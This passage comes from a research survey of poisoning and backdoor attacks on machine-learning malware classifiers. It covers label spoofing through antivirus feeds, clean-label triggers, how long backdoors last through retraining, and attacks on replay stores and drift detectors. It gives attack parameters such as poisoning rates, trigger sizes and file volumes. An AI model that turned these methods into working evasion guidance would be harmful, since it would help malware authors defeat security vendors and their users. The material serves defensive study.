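At a poisoning rate of 1%, the models' detection rates fell by 1.3 to 11.6 points when the false-alarm rate was 0.1%. When the false-alarm rate was 1%, no model lost more than two points. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 15%, which is more than any model lost in this test. The largest drop, the neural network's, is uncertain because that model's detection rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across ten random splits of the data even without poison.

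A second attack used far fewer files and targeted a single benign app, TikTok. Lan and colleagues created five slightly altered versions of the app's feature vector and labelled them malicious, for a poisoning rate of 0.015%. With the models set to allow 1% false alarms, four of the five models classified the unaltered TikTok app as malicious in all ten runs, and the fifth, a neural network, did so in eight. Malware detection hardly changed.

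Results were mixed at the stricter setting of 0.1% false alarms. Adding five versions never made the linear model or the boosted trees fail, but the other three models failed in six to nine of the ten runs. The linear model still classified TikTok correctly after the researchers added 1,000 versions. The test also used one app, and the altered versions existed only as feature vectors.

The first attack lowers detection of malware in general, and the second causes a false alarm about a harmless program, so neither hides a specific malware family. But Lan and colleagues show that an outsider can control the label that engines give a file, at least when that label is "malicious".

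### Why it is harder to get malware labelled benign

Hiding a malware family requires getting its files labelled benign, which the usual labelling rules make harder than getting benign files labelled malicious. Under a five-engine rule, an attacker can get a benign file labelled malicious by making five of 60 or 70 engines flag it. Malware is labelled benign under a zero-engine rule only if none of the engines flag it.

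In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang and colleagues tried both directions on Windows programs. When they targeted one antivirus engine at a time, small changes to a malicious file usually turned the engine's verdict to benign. The success rate ranged from 83% of files for Microsoft Defender to 99% for Vba32. A vendor that takes its labels from one engine is therefore highly vulnerable to this attack.

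VirusTotal was much harder. Altering 30 malicious files lowered the average number of engines flagging them from 52.4 to 29.4. Every labelling rule described so far would still keep a file with 29 detections out of the benign set. Altering 30 benign files to look malicious raised the average from zero to 25.9, enough for a "malicious" label under most rules. Yang and colleagues roughly estimate that changes aimed at about 70 engines would still be small, but they did not test this.

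The researchers did test what would happen if wrong labels got through. They ran 13 antivirus engines themselves and labelled a file benign only if all 13 agreed. They made altered copies of 30 malicious files that all 13 engines called benign, along with copies of 30 benign files that the engines called malicious, and added both to the training data of eight classifiers. The retrained classifiers missed the original malicious files 54% of the time on average with five copies per target, and 97% of the time with 100 copies. Their average F1 score on clean files fell only from 97.43% to 97.37%.

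The paper's poisoning rate of 0.06% is for each target. The copies for all 60 targets made up 3.7% of the training set. In a separate test with one target, a WannaCry ransomware file, five copies fooled four of the eight classifiers and 100 copies fooled all eight.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to hiding malware through spoofed labels. But it targeted individual files, and Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the classifiers also missed other members of the same families. A classifier might miss a whole family along with one target if the family's files are nearly identical. If the family has many different versions, the attacker would probably have to poison the training data around each one.

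### New files and changing labels

A malware author may not need to make engines miss a file they already detect, because a new version of a malware family can reach the feed before any engine detects it. According to van Liebergen and colleagues' figures, roughly 0.6% of files that look benign on arrival are malware that several engines later detect, even when nobody is trying to poison a classifier.

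That is close to the 0.5% in Košťál and Jureček's experiment, but such accidental errors presumably come from many unrelated families. An attacker would concentrate errors in one family by submitting many undetected versions of it shortly before a vendor collects its data. None of the experiments above tested this. The attacker would need enough versions to outweigh the family's correctly labelled files, and each would have to go undetected until the vendor assigned its final label. Staying undetected is much harder with EMBER2024's wait of at least 30 days than with same-day labelling.

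It is not obvious how long a vendor should wait. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected daily labels for more than 14,000 files over a year for *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, partly because researchers did not know when a label had settled. Vendors update their engines, and VirusTotal changes which engines it runs on a file. *Maat* (2020) warns that a threshold that once gave the most accurate labels may stop doing so after such a change, even for the same file.

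*Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that the changes had a negligible effect on the labels of benign apps and the greatest effect on malicious apps, especially recent ones. A vendor needs those recent apps when it retrains to catch new malware. The paper recommends rescanning apps and choosing the threshold that works best at the time, instead of keeping a fixed number such as four.

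A new scan helps only if the vendor replaces the old label and retrains. It also doesn't show when a verdict changed. When the 2020 paper appeared, VirusTotal did not give researchers a file's scan history, so a vendor that wanted to compare old and new verdicts had to save the earlier reports itself.

*Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* found that the family names automatic systems assign to files change over time, partly because VirusTotal's results change. A vendor could therefore see a family's detection rate rise or fall between two updates simply because files had moved into or out of that family.

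## What can an attacker do when every label is correct?

Clean-label poisoning lets an outsider avoid the difficult step of getting malware labelled benign. The attacker submits harmless programs, which the antivirus engines don't flag and the vendor correctly labels benign. These programs poison the training data because the attacker has added the same unusual feature to all of them and will later add it to malware.

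A small example shows how true labels can teach a false rule. Suppose a classifier gives each file a score m, from 0 to 10, for its resemblance to malware. It also checks for one harmless oddity that almost no program has, and records t = 1 if the file has it and t = 0 if not. It flags the file as malicious when

m − wt > 5

where w is a weight that training sets. If no training file has the oddity, w makes no difference and stays at zero.

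An attacker then adds 20 harmless programs that all have the oddity and look suspicious for innocent reasons, with m = 7. While w is zero, the classifier wrongly flags all 20. Raising w to 2 fixes those errors and changes no other verdict, since no other file has the oddity. The classifier then also misses malware with m = 7 if its author adds the oddity.

The result depends on how suspicious the 20 programs look. If they had looked typically benign, with m = 2, the classifier would have labeled them correctly from the start, and training would not have raised w. A weight of 2 also doesn't hide malware with m = 9, which needs a weight of at least 4. The attacker therefore does best with harmless programs that look a lot like malware, and the most blatant malware is the hardest to hide. Real training is less clear-cut because it usually keeps adjusting weights after the classifier stops making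 errors, but both patterns appear in experiments.

In this example the oddity is the trigger, and the exception that the classifier learns is the backdoor. Severi and colleagues define an ideal backdoor by comparing the poisoned classifier, F_b, with a classifier F trained on clean data:

For any file x without the trigger: F_b(x) = F(x)

For a malicious file x* with the trigger: F(x*) = malicious, but F_b(x*) = benign

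Real attacks only approximate the first condition, because retraining always changes a few verdicts. The second condition requires the clean classifier to catch the triggered file. If it doesn't, the trigger is an evasion technique that works without poisoning.

### One file at a time

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes StingRay, an early clean-label attack on malware detection that has no trigger and targets a single file. To protect one malicious Android app, the attacker takes benign apps that already resemble it, copies about ten of its features into each, and counts on antivirus engines to keep labelling them benign. If the malicious app has enough close neighbours with benign labels, the retrained classifier classifies it as benign too, without the attacker having to alter it.

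Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 such attacks on their own version of Drebin, a linear Android classifier. They allowed up to 425 poisoned apps per attack, or 0.5% of the training set. Half the attacks succeeded, with 77 poisoned apps on average, and the classifier kept about 99% of its F1 score.

The attacker in those runs knew the training data, the algorithm and every feature. Hiding some of the features made the attack much less successful. An attacker who knew 20% of them would have expected 79% of attacks to work, based on tests against their own copy of the classifier, but only 3% worked against the real one. With 60% of the features known, the attacker would have expected 77% to work, but only 12% did. Suciu and colleagues note that security companies often keep some features secret for this reason. Limiting which features the attacker could change also reduced the success rate, which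 fell to 32% when the attacker could alter only the roughly 40% of features that come from an app's manifest (the file that declares its permissions and components).

They also checked whether the modified apps would still be labeled benign. They built 19,632 of them and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of the 11,847 whose originals still counted as benign, 89% kept the benign label under Drebin's rule, which classifies an app as malicious if at least two engines flag it. The other 11% would have entered the training set labeled as malware and presumably worked against the attacker.

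### Any malware with the trigger

Severi and colleagues, in a paper first circulated in 2020 and published in 2021, described a backdoor that extends protection from a single file to any malicious program to which its author adds the trigger, including programs that don't exist yet.

They worked with EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, half of them benign. They chose the trigger with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a classifier's verdict among the features. SHAP showed which features had the most influence, and where the classifier had little evidence either way. They then put a trigger made of eight of the 2,351 features into 6,000 benign files, poisoning 1% of the training set.

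An ensemble of decision trees trained on this data detected less than 3% of the triggered malware that the clean model had caught. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. With only 1,500 poisoned files, it missed about 69% of the triggered malware. The attack was less effective against a neural network. With a 16-feature trigger and 1% poisoning, the network caught 37% of the triggered malware, while the tree ensemble caught almost none. The network's detection rate fell below 1% only when the trigger was enlarged to 128 features.

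In these experiments, the attacker could set each feature to any value found in benign files, whether or not a working program could have that combination of values. To test a more realistic attack, Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that modifies actual Windows programs. It could reliably control only 17 features. Many of the others are computed with the hashing trick, which makes it very hard to find a change to the file that produces a desired value.

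With those 17 features and 1% poisoning, the tree ensemble caught 45% of triggered malware when the attacker could only query the victim's model, and 55% when the attacker had to design the trigger on a different type of model. In the hardest case for the attacker, they also had just a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous trigger. The detection rate on triggered malware then fell by only about 11 points at 1% poisoning and 40 points at 4%. Evading the classifier about half the time is still very useful to a criminal with many victims, but evasion was nearly certain in the first experiment.

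Modifying malware can also break it. Severi and colleagues tried to add the tree ensemble's trigger to 100 malicious programs. A sandbox had detected 93 of them as malicious before any changes, but afterwards only 47 of the 100 were usable programs that it still detected. The modification tool failed on some, mostly because they were already too large for the trigger, and others no longer showed malicious behaviour. Harmless programs survived modification more often. The tool succeeded on 75 of 100, all of which still looked benign in the sandbox. An attacker can discard the failures, and one who writes new malware can design it around the trigger from the start.

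The number of files may be a bigger obstacle. Severi and colleagues give a range for the size of commercial classifiers' training sets that includes 100 million files. Poisoning 1% of a set that size would take a million programs, or about 2,740 a day for a year. The volume alone might not stand out in a feed the size of VirusTotal's, but the programs would all share a trigger.

They would also have to end up among the vendor's benign examples. A vendor that took only malware from the feed, and got its harmless software from customers or known publishers, would keep most of them out. Severi and colleagues argue that vendors can't easily do this because harmless software is so varied, with custom programs and many versions of popular ones, that a feed is the practical way to cover it. It is unclear how many vendors this argument applies to.

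### Chosen files

*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) proposes hiding individual malicious files rather than a whole family, because a vendor can notice the loss of a family by testing each family separately. The attacker picks one malicious file, finds the benign files most similar to it, and adds the same trigger to all of them. The trigger consists of extra parts that don't affect how a Windows program runs.

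In a test on 23,400 malicious files from 234 families in EMBER, this attack needed far more poisoned data than the one by Severi and colleagues.

| Classifier | Poisoning rate that cut detection of the chosen file to 50% | Poisoning rate that cut it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| Neural network | 3.7% | 7.5% |

Cutting detection to zero took between 45,000 and 52,000 files in EMBER. Shapira and colleagues estimate that a real attack would need a few million, which they think a state or a large company could manage with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Alternatively, they suggest, an attacker could slip the trigger into a popular open-source library, so that other people's software carries it into the feed. This would spread the trigger faster, but to arbitrary programs instead of ones resembling the malware. The attack worked less well when the files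 were chosen at random.

The high poisoning rates also lowered overall accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points, more than the 0.23 points by which Krisiloff's classifier changed in an ordinary update. An attentive vendor might investigate a drop that large.

Shapira and colleagues report that the poisoned classifier still detected the rest of the chosen file's family. But those files didn't carry the trigger, so the test doesn't show whether the backdoor was specific to the chosen file. Another criminal who learned the trigger might also have been able to use it.

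They argue that Severi and colleagues' best results depend on changes that can't be made to real programs. They report that their own attack did 16% better at 4% poisoning when both attacks were restricted to changes that real files allow. They tested it on several real samples of the WannaCry ransomware. At 8% poisoning, the classifier missed the samples containing the trigger, and its accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point.

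For comparison, the paper includes an attack on entire families that uses no trigger. It alters benign examples until they resemble the target family's files in the features the classifier relies on, but keeps their benign labels. At 1% poisoning, the tree ensemble's average detection rate for the target family fell from 95% to 47%. When the training data contained none of the family's own files, it fell to 39%.

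This attack comes closer than the other clean-label attacks to hiding a family outright, since the classifier would miss unmodified copies. It was also conspicuous, because overall accuracy dropped from 98% to 95%, more than ten times the change in Krisiloff's update. At 8% poisoning, the classifiers lost around ten points of accuracy. The altered examples existed only as feature vectors, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that many of the changes would break a real program.

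### One author's family

The *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack, which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in final form in 2023, starts from the observation that malware authors have little reason to protect their competitors. A backdoor that works for all malware changes the classifier more than any one author needs. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a trigger that would meet three conditions at once:

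- A file from the author's own family that carries the trigger should look benign.
- Any other malware that carries the trigger should still look malicious.
- A benign file that carries the trigger should still look benign.

The idea is that files by one author share traits, and the backdoor should open only when a file has both those traits and the trigger. In the scoring example, w would then apply only to files that also look like the author's work. The third condition keeps the trigger from causing false alarms, which could draw attention to it. The attacker uses their own model to search for a suitable trigger, then adds it to ordinary benign apps, so the poisoned set contains no malware.

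Yang and colleagues tested ten Android families at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 100 apps in a training set of roughly 100,000. The table gives results from the 2022 preprint for seven of the families. The attack success rates count only apps that the clean classifier would have caught.

| Protected family | Apps in family | Attack success rate, protected family | Attack success rate, other malware with the trigger | F1 on ordinary files |
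|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% | 0.927 |
| Youmi | 65 | 80.0% | 47.6% | 0.928 |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% | 0.927 |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% | 0.927 |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% | 0.925 |
| Revmob | 631 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 0.925 |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% | 0.923 |

The backdoors barely changed performance on ordinary files from the clean classifier's F1 of 0.926. At most 0.09% of benign apps with a trigger were wrongly flagged as malware.

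The attack was less selective for some families than for others. The trigger for Leadbolt hid 92.7% of that family and only 8.7% of other malware, but the triggers for Cussul and Revmob hid more than 60% of other malware. Yang and colleagues found that Cussul and Tencentprotect share many features with other malware, so a trigger that works for them tends to work for others. This fits Rose and colleagues' finding that a group surrounded by examples with the same correct label is hard to single out. Hiding other malware doesn't directly harm the malware author, and the strongest detection method Yang and colleagues tried missed even the Cussul backdoor.

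Airpush's trigger, by contrast, rarely worked for other malware, but the classifier still detected a quarter of Airpush's own apps. Those apps tended to have many malicious features, like the file with m = 9 in the scoring example, and a small trigger may not have outweighed them. When the researchers changed the balance between the three conditions, success on Airpush rose to 90.8%, but leakage rose from 12.3% to 42.3%.

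In the main experiment, the attacker had the vendor's full training data and the same neural network design. Yang and colleagues then removed some of these advantages for three of the families.

| Change to the experiment | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 97.9% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Attacker has 20% of the training data | 92.9% | 77.7% | 90.6% |
| Attacker has 10% of the training data | 95.0% | 75.0% | 49.4% |
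| Attacker designs the trigger on a much smaller network | 95.0% | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Vendor already has two-thirds of the family, labelled malicious | 99.6% | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| Attacker modifies real apps | 92.5% | 79.1% | 92.0% |

Most of these results are strong, but the smaller network produced a Leadbolt trigger that also hid 65.9% of other malware. The fifth row is good news for the attacker, since a vendor will often have older samples of a family. It also implies that the main experiment treated each family as new to the vendor.

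For the last row, the researchers built triggers out of code from benign apps. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the classifier's 10,000 features. Inserting this code often changed other features too, but the attack usually still worked.

All of these tests used the same type of classifier and gave the attacker the exact list of features. They don't resolve the problem Suciu and colleagues found with hidden features, or show what would happen if the vendor used decision trees.

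Yang and colleagues also divided their apps into training and test sets at random instead of by date, to keep concept drift out of the results. That makes sense for studying the backdoor on its own, but a real attacker can't avoid drift. The vendor trains the poisoned model some time after the attacker designs the trigger, and the malware comes later still. Malware authors can control changes in their own malware but not in everyone else's software. Chen and colleagues' Android classifier deteriorated badly within six months, so the conditions an attacker designed a trigger for could soon be out of date.

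At 0.1%, an attacker would need to plant 100,000 poisoned files in a training set of 100 million, or about 274 a day for a year. That is a tenth of the number needed at Severi and colleagues' 1%. It is a substantial job, but a well-organised group could automate it.

### How few files are enough?

In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) needed only thirty files to teach a classifier their trigger. They argue that earlier attacks wasted most of their poison. Many features in malware datasets can take a huge range of values, but real programs use only a few of them. A trigger made of rare values seldom appears in other files, so the classifier can learn it from a handful of examples. Tian and colleagues also chose benign files that looked unlike typical benign software, which forces the classifier to rely on the trigger, as in the scoring example.

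They added 30 such files to EMBER, 0.01% of its benign training files. A neural network trained on the result caught 0.2% of malware carrying a four-feature trigger and almost none carrying a 16-feature trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary files remained about 99.3%.

Android classifiers were harder to attack. Their features are mostly ones and zeros, so there are no rare values to exploit, and the attacker needs a larger trigger. With ten poisoned apps, the classifier caught 53% of triggered malware when the trigger had four features, but only 5% with 16 features and under 1% with 32.

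If the same share were enough in a training set of 100 million files, an attacker would need about 5,000 files, or 14 a day for a year, which one person could submit. The number needed might not even grow in proportion to the training set. In the scoring example, the result depends on how many other files have the oddity, and adding ordinary files doesn't change that. But a very large collection is more likely to contain real programs with the same rare values, including some malware. None of these experiments used a training set of commercial size, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

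The 30-file result also assumes that the attacker has the vendor's exact data, model and features. Tian and colleagues then restricted the trigger to 16 features that an attacker can control in real Windows programs, and designed it on a neural network without the vendor's data. This attack was relatively ineffective against a tree ensemble, even with thousands of poisoned files, which they attribute to the different way trees divide up the data. Trees aren't safe in general, though, because Severi and colleagues had found them easier to fool than neural networks. An attacker apparently has to know which kind of model the vendor uses.

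All of Tian and colleagues' experiments assume that the attacker knows the feature set, which they admit may be impractical. They respond that an attacker could plant several backdoors based on different features, and that vendors can't do without well-known signs of malware such as access to contacts or text messages. This is plausible, and secrecy about the features may also hinder a trigger less than it hindered StingRay, because the only features the vendor must record are those the trigger uses. But Tian and colleagues didn't test the idea, and Suciu and colleagues' results are a reason to test it.

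Tian and colleagues also cast doubt on some earlier successes. They tried the triggers from Severi and colleagues' stealthier method on unpoisoned classifiers. The Windows classifier missed 56% of malware with a four-feature trigger and 81% with a 16-feature one, and the Android classifier missed 99% with a 32-feature trigger. By the second condition in the definition of a backdoor, these successes are mostly cases of evasion. The kind of trigger behind Severi and colleagues' best result on EMBER had no effect on the unpoisoned Windows classifier, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

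### Newer data and newer classifiers

Most of these attacks used data from 2018 or earlier. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach of Severi and colleagues on tree ensembles, using the 2018 version of EMBER and the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024. They poisoned 1% of the training set and limited the trigger to features that a real attacker could probably change, 17 in the older data and 19 in the newer.

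The attack success rate was 78% on the older data but only 16% on the newer when the trigger used rare values and the benign files were chosen at random. Choosing benign files that resembled malware raised the rates to 98% and 99%. The older dataset seems to overstate the danger of careless attacks but has little effect on the results for careful ones. Utomo and colleagues changed only feature vectors and built no working programs. Their most effective triggers were also the easiest for a standard filter to find.

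An attacker may not have many harmless programs that already look like malware. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, propose making them. Their method alters a harmless program, without changing what it does, until the vendor's current detector scores it as more suspicious, then adds the trigger. They report much higher success than with the trigger alone, especially at low poisoning rates, and say that outside antivirus engines still classified the altered programs as benign.

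RAMP targets neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, so there is no list of features for the vendor to keep secret. It also assumes that the vendor updates an existing model with new files instead of training a new one. The attacker needs to query the detector repeatedly and see the maliciousness score it gives each version of a program. A VirusTotal report gives only each engine's verdict, so an attacker would have to get the scores elsewhere, for instance from a product that displays them. A vendor that shows customers only a yes or no would make the attack considerably harder.

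## Does the poison survive repeated retraining?

Almost every attack described so far involved only one training run. But a vendor retrains the next week or month, and a backdoor that one update removes is worth much less to a criminal than one that lasts a year. How long the poison lasts depends largely on what the vendor reuses each time: the old files, the old model or the old model's verdicts.

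| Update scheme | How poison enters | How long it stays | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch on the full archive | with any month's files | as long as the files stay in the archive | correctly labelled files that contradict it |
| Retraining from scratch on a sliding window, such as the latest 12 months | with any month's files | until the files are older than the window | contradicting files, then expiry |
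| Incremental updates, which train the old model further on new files and a sample of old ones (replay) | with the new files or through the stored sample | in the model itself, possibly after the vendor deletes the files | later updates that overwrite what the model learned |
| Active learning | among the few files that the selection rule sends to analysts | as long as the vendor keeps those files | analysts' labels on malware that the model misses |
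| Pseudo-labelling, in which the model labels its own new training files | when the current model confidently mislabels a file | indefinitely, and it can grow | labels from an outside source |

### One batch of poison

Suppose a vendor already has 11 million files and collects a million more each month. An attacker gets 10,000 poisoned files into the January batch and then stops. The table below gives the poison's share of the training data at later updates. In the incremental case, the vendor trains on each month's new files plus 100,000 older ones drawn at random from everything it has stored.

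| Update | Full archive | 12-month window | Incremental with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.083% | 0.083% | 0.91% |
| February | 0.077% | 0.083% | 0.008% |
| December | 0.043% | 0.083% | 0.004% |
| Following January | 0.042% | 0% | 0.004% |

In the archive, the poisoned share of the training data halves in a year but never reaches zero. In the window, it holds steady for 12 updates and then drops to zero. The incremental vendor trains on one batch with a poisoned share 11 times as high as the others', and later batches contain only traces. But that vendor also keeps the model trained on the poisoned batch, so the share of poison in February's data is a poor guide to how February's model will behave.

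The poison can keep working even as its share of the archive falls, because most new files do nothing to counteract it. In the earlier straight-boundary example, 20 mislabelled files outweighed the target family's 10 correctly labelled ones. A million new files that look nothing like the family would leave that balance unchanged. The boundary moves back only when the feed supplies at least 11 more correctly labelled samples of the family. That might take days for an active family, but the archive can stay poisoned for years if the malware's author holds back new versions.

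Removing a backdoor takes different training data, namely malware that carries the trigger and is labeled "malicious". A malware author who uses the trigger widely gives antivirus engines and analysts more chances to catch these files, and each one they label correctly makes the next model less likely to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is benign. Using the backdoor therefore tends to weaken it, as long as the vendor's labels don't come from the poisoned model.

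The attacker can also keep sending poison. With a 12-month training window, the attacker would need to replace the 10,000 files once a year. Hiding a trigger in a popular open-source library, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, would avoid that work.

The schemes also differ in how easily a vendor can clean up. A vendor that retrains from scratch can delete the poisoned files, and the next model will have no trace of them. A vendor that updates its model incrementally has to go back to a copy from before the poisoning and redo every update since, which is possible only if it saved that copy and still has the files used in those updates.

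### Forgetting without an attacker

A 12-month window also discards every family's old samples. Incremental updates have a similar problem even when the vendor deletes nothing, because training on new files can overwrite what the model learned from old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) updated a neural network month by month on the 2018 EMBER data, with no attacker involved, and tested it each time on held-out files from every month so far. When each update used only the new month's files, the network averaged 93.1% accuracy over the year, compared with 96.4% when it was retrained on all the data so far. The 3.3-point gap is many times larger than the change in Krisiloff's ordinary update.

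Malware families come and go quickly, which makes forgetting worse. January's data contained 913 families, and only 551 of them reappeared in February, alongside 425 new ones. A February update without replay therefore had no examples of 362 families that the model had seen a month earlier. Rahman and colleagues point out that an attacker could bring back old malware once a classifier has forgotten it. They call this a retrograde malware attack, which requires no poison.

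The loss is hard to see if a vendor tests only on recent files. *RETROFIT* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2025) trained Android classifiers on data from 2014 to 2018, one year at a time. The table gives F1 scores after the 2018 update.

| Training method | Malware from earlier years | Malware from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| First year only, never updated | 0.759 | 0.425 |
| Each new year's data only | 0.656 | 0.942 |
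| All years together | 0.943 | 0.938 |
| *RETROFIT*, without old data | 0.877 | 0.940 |

The model updated only with new data did slightly better on 2018 malware than the one trained on everything, but on older malware it did worse than a model that had not been updated since the first year. A classifier may therefore stop detecting a family because of how it is updated and not because of an attack, which complicates monitoring.

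Replaying old files during each update reduces forgetting. In the EMBER experiment, adding 10,000 randomly chosen old files to each update raised average accuracy from 93.1% to 94.1%, and adding 200,000 raised it to 95.9%. Rahman and colleagues did somewhat better with small samples by selecting the malware separately from each family, half of it typical of the family and half unusual. Accuracy with 10,000 files was then 94.7%.

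Vendors may not keep every old file, because storage and training costs grow with the archive. He and colleagues add that rules on retaining and sharing malware or proprietary programs can make old files unavailable. Their method uses the previous model in place of the missing data. It merges the old and new models, favouring the old model's prediction wherever that model is confident of the correct label. This recovers most of the lost accuracy. It might also carry over a backdoor from the old model, but they did not test for this.

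### Backdoors in models that keep learning

If incremental updates erase what a classifier learned about old malware families, they might erase old backdoors too. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) tested this mainly on small images. In the most relevant experiment, a network learned two new kinds of object in each of five rounds, and the attacker planted a backdoor in the first round only.

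Three existing backdoor attacks became less effective with repeated retraining. With one common training method, their success rates averaged 73–75% over the five rounds but dropped markedly in later rounds. In one example with another method, the trigger made the network label a picture of a dog as a cat. The clean-label backdoor had stopped working on that picture by the second round, and the other two had stopped by the third and fourth.

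Guo and colleagues then designed two attacks that survived retraining, with average success rates of 92% and 90%. The first tampers with the code that calculates the model's errors during training, which reinforces the backdoor in every round. The second needs control of only one round. It places the backdoor in the parts of the network that matter most to that round's task, because later training changes those parts least. In one test, the weights in those parts changed by 0.05 on average over the later rounds, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen parts.

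A contributor to a threat-intelligence feed can do neither, and submitting files is closer to the three attacks that faded. But a vendor that builds on a downloaded model or uses someone else's training code would be exposed to the lasting attacks, however carefully it screened its feed.

A backdoor in a malware classifier probably won't fade at the same speed as the one in the image experiment. Each round of that experiment introduced new kinds of object, which forces large changes in a network. A malware classifier has the same task at every update, separating malicious files from benign ones, so its weights may change less and a backdoor may last longer. Methods that help a model retain old knowledge could also help the attacker. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *BadGCL* that these methods can also preserve an early backdoor in models trained on graphs, such as citation networks,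 although their attacker controls the whole first round of training.

Replay gives attackers another target, the stored sample of old data. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, attacked this store in a network intrusion detector. The system learned eight classes of traffic in four rounds, and the store held 1%, 5% or 10% of each class. The attacker could edit the stored records but not the model.

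When the attacker changed every stored label, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, even with the smallest store. No vendor would release such a model. The backdoor attack, in which the attacker added a timing pattern to some stored records and labelled them benign, was harder to notice. Accuracy was still 99.92% with the smallest store and 97.76% with the largest. In six of nine measurements, 95–100% of the targeted attack traffic with the pattern passed as benign.

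The other three measurements came out above 100%, which is impossible. Ariffin and colleagues trace this to small counts and to test data that still contained triggers from earlier rounds, so the success rates are only approximate. The attacker also tampered with the store again after every update, so the experiment shows what continued access can do but not how long the effects of a single act of tampering would last.

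If an outsider can only submit files, the vendor's sampling rule determines whether those files enter the store. Under the *MADAR* rule, benign files are chosen at random, so clean-label poison would get no more than its proportional share, about 83 of the 100,000 replayed files in the February example. For malware, one version of the rule gives every family the same number of places and keeps every file from small families. This protects against forgetting rare families, but it would also keep harmless files that an attacker had spoofed into one of them. A vendor can realistically rescan a store of this size before each update and compare it with a protected copy, which is much harder to do for a whole archive.

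### Poison that has to look unfamiliar

Active learning makes the model harder to poison, because an attacker has to get files chosen for analysts to review. To use the backdoor later, the attacker has to keep malware from being chosen, and malware that looks unfamiliar will go to an analyst.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, by Yang, Lie and Papernot, is the closest study of this conflict. They used two datasets with real dates. The Windows data, from BODMAS, had 22,306 training files up to September 2019 and 6,212 files from November. The Android data, from AndroZoo, had 45,489 training apps from 2019 and 4,103 apps from February 2020. The classifier was a small neural network, and a separate drift detector ranked the later files by how unfamiliar they looked. Analysts examined the top 500. Malware got through only if the classifier labeled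 it benign and the detector ranked it below the top 500.

The attacker knew a tenth of the training files and built substitute models from them to design a trigger. For Windows, the trigger could use only the 17 features that Severi and colleagues' tool could reliably control. The attacker then added the trigger to benign files. The vendor put the ones that looked most unfamiliar into the training set with correct labels and retrained from scratch.

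The attack almost always succeeded against the classifier alone. With the largest trigger and a substitute model like the vendor's, the success rate was 100% with just 100 poisoned Windows files and 99.98% with 500 poisoned Android apps. But the researchers' own evasion tests show that the trigger achieved most of this success without any poison.

| Trigger | Success against the clean classifier | Success against the poisoned classifier |
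|---|---|---|
| Windows, smallest | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, largest | 100% | 100% |
| Android, up to 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, up to 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

The training data for the poisoned models in this table included 1,000 poisoned Windows files or 4,000 poisoned Android apps. Poisoning added about 8 to 16 points for the smaller triggers and almost nothing for the larger ones. The near-perfect results are mostly due to evasion rather than poisoning, as with some of the triggers that Tian and colleagues re-examined.

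With a drift detector in place, adding more poison sometimes made the combined attack less successful. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested two detectors. The first, CADE, uses an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses each file's features into a short code and then rebuilds an approximation of the features from it. Training also pulls the codes of benign files towards one centre and those of malware towards another. A file whose code is far from both centres counts as unfamiliar. The second detector, Transcendent, uses distance from a decision boundary to measure how typical a file is of its predicted class. It can work on the autoencoder's codes or on the classifier's own internal values.

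The autoencoder has to give different poisoned files different codes to rebuild them, and only a limited number fit near the benign centre. The researchers explain that as poisoned files accumulate, training pushes files with the trigger outwards. Malware with the trigger then ends up in the same outlying region, where the detector is more likely to send it to an analyst.

Their measurements partly support this. When the code had eight numbers and the attacker designed the trigger on a similar autoencoder, the average distance of triggered Windows malware from the benign centre doubled, from 1.15 to 2.33, as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. The distance barely changed when the attacker designed the trigger on a classifier instead. With a code of 128 numbers, the Windows files did not move outwards, although the Android apps did when the attacker designed the trigger on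 an autoencoder.

Defenders can't count on attackers to use more poisoned files than they need, since 100 were enough to fool the classifier. If the detector is built differently from the classifier, the attacker has to fool both, and those goals partly conflict. In the Windows tests, Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used the classifier's internal values than when it used a separate autoencoder.

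The experiment made poisoning easier than it would be in practice. Every file the vendor added to the training set was poison, whereas genuine new files would normally compete for analysts' time. At 500 files a month, the 4,000 poisoned apps would have taken up the analysts' entire budget for eight months. In the other direction, the budget was generous, covering 8% of the later Windows files and 12% of the Android apps, whereas Haque and colleagues' figures imply that real analysts see less than 1%. The researchers retrained only once, and they aimed to hide any malware with the trigger rather than one family.

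### When the model picks or labels its own training data

Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit their active-learning method by crafting apps that the model finds hard to classify. Once the selection rule picks these apps, honest analysts would label them correctly, and those labels could gradually shift the decision boundary. The researchers say that every published active-learning method shares this risk and that defending against it is an open problem.

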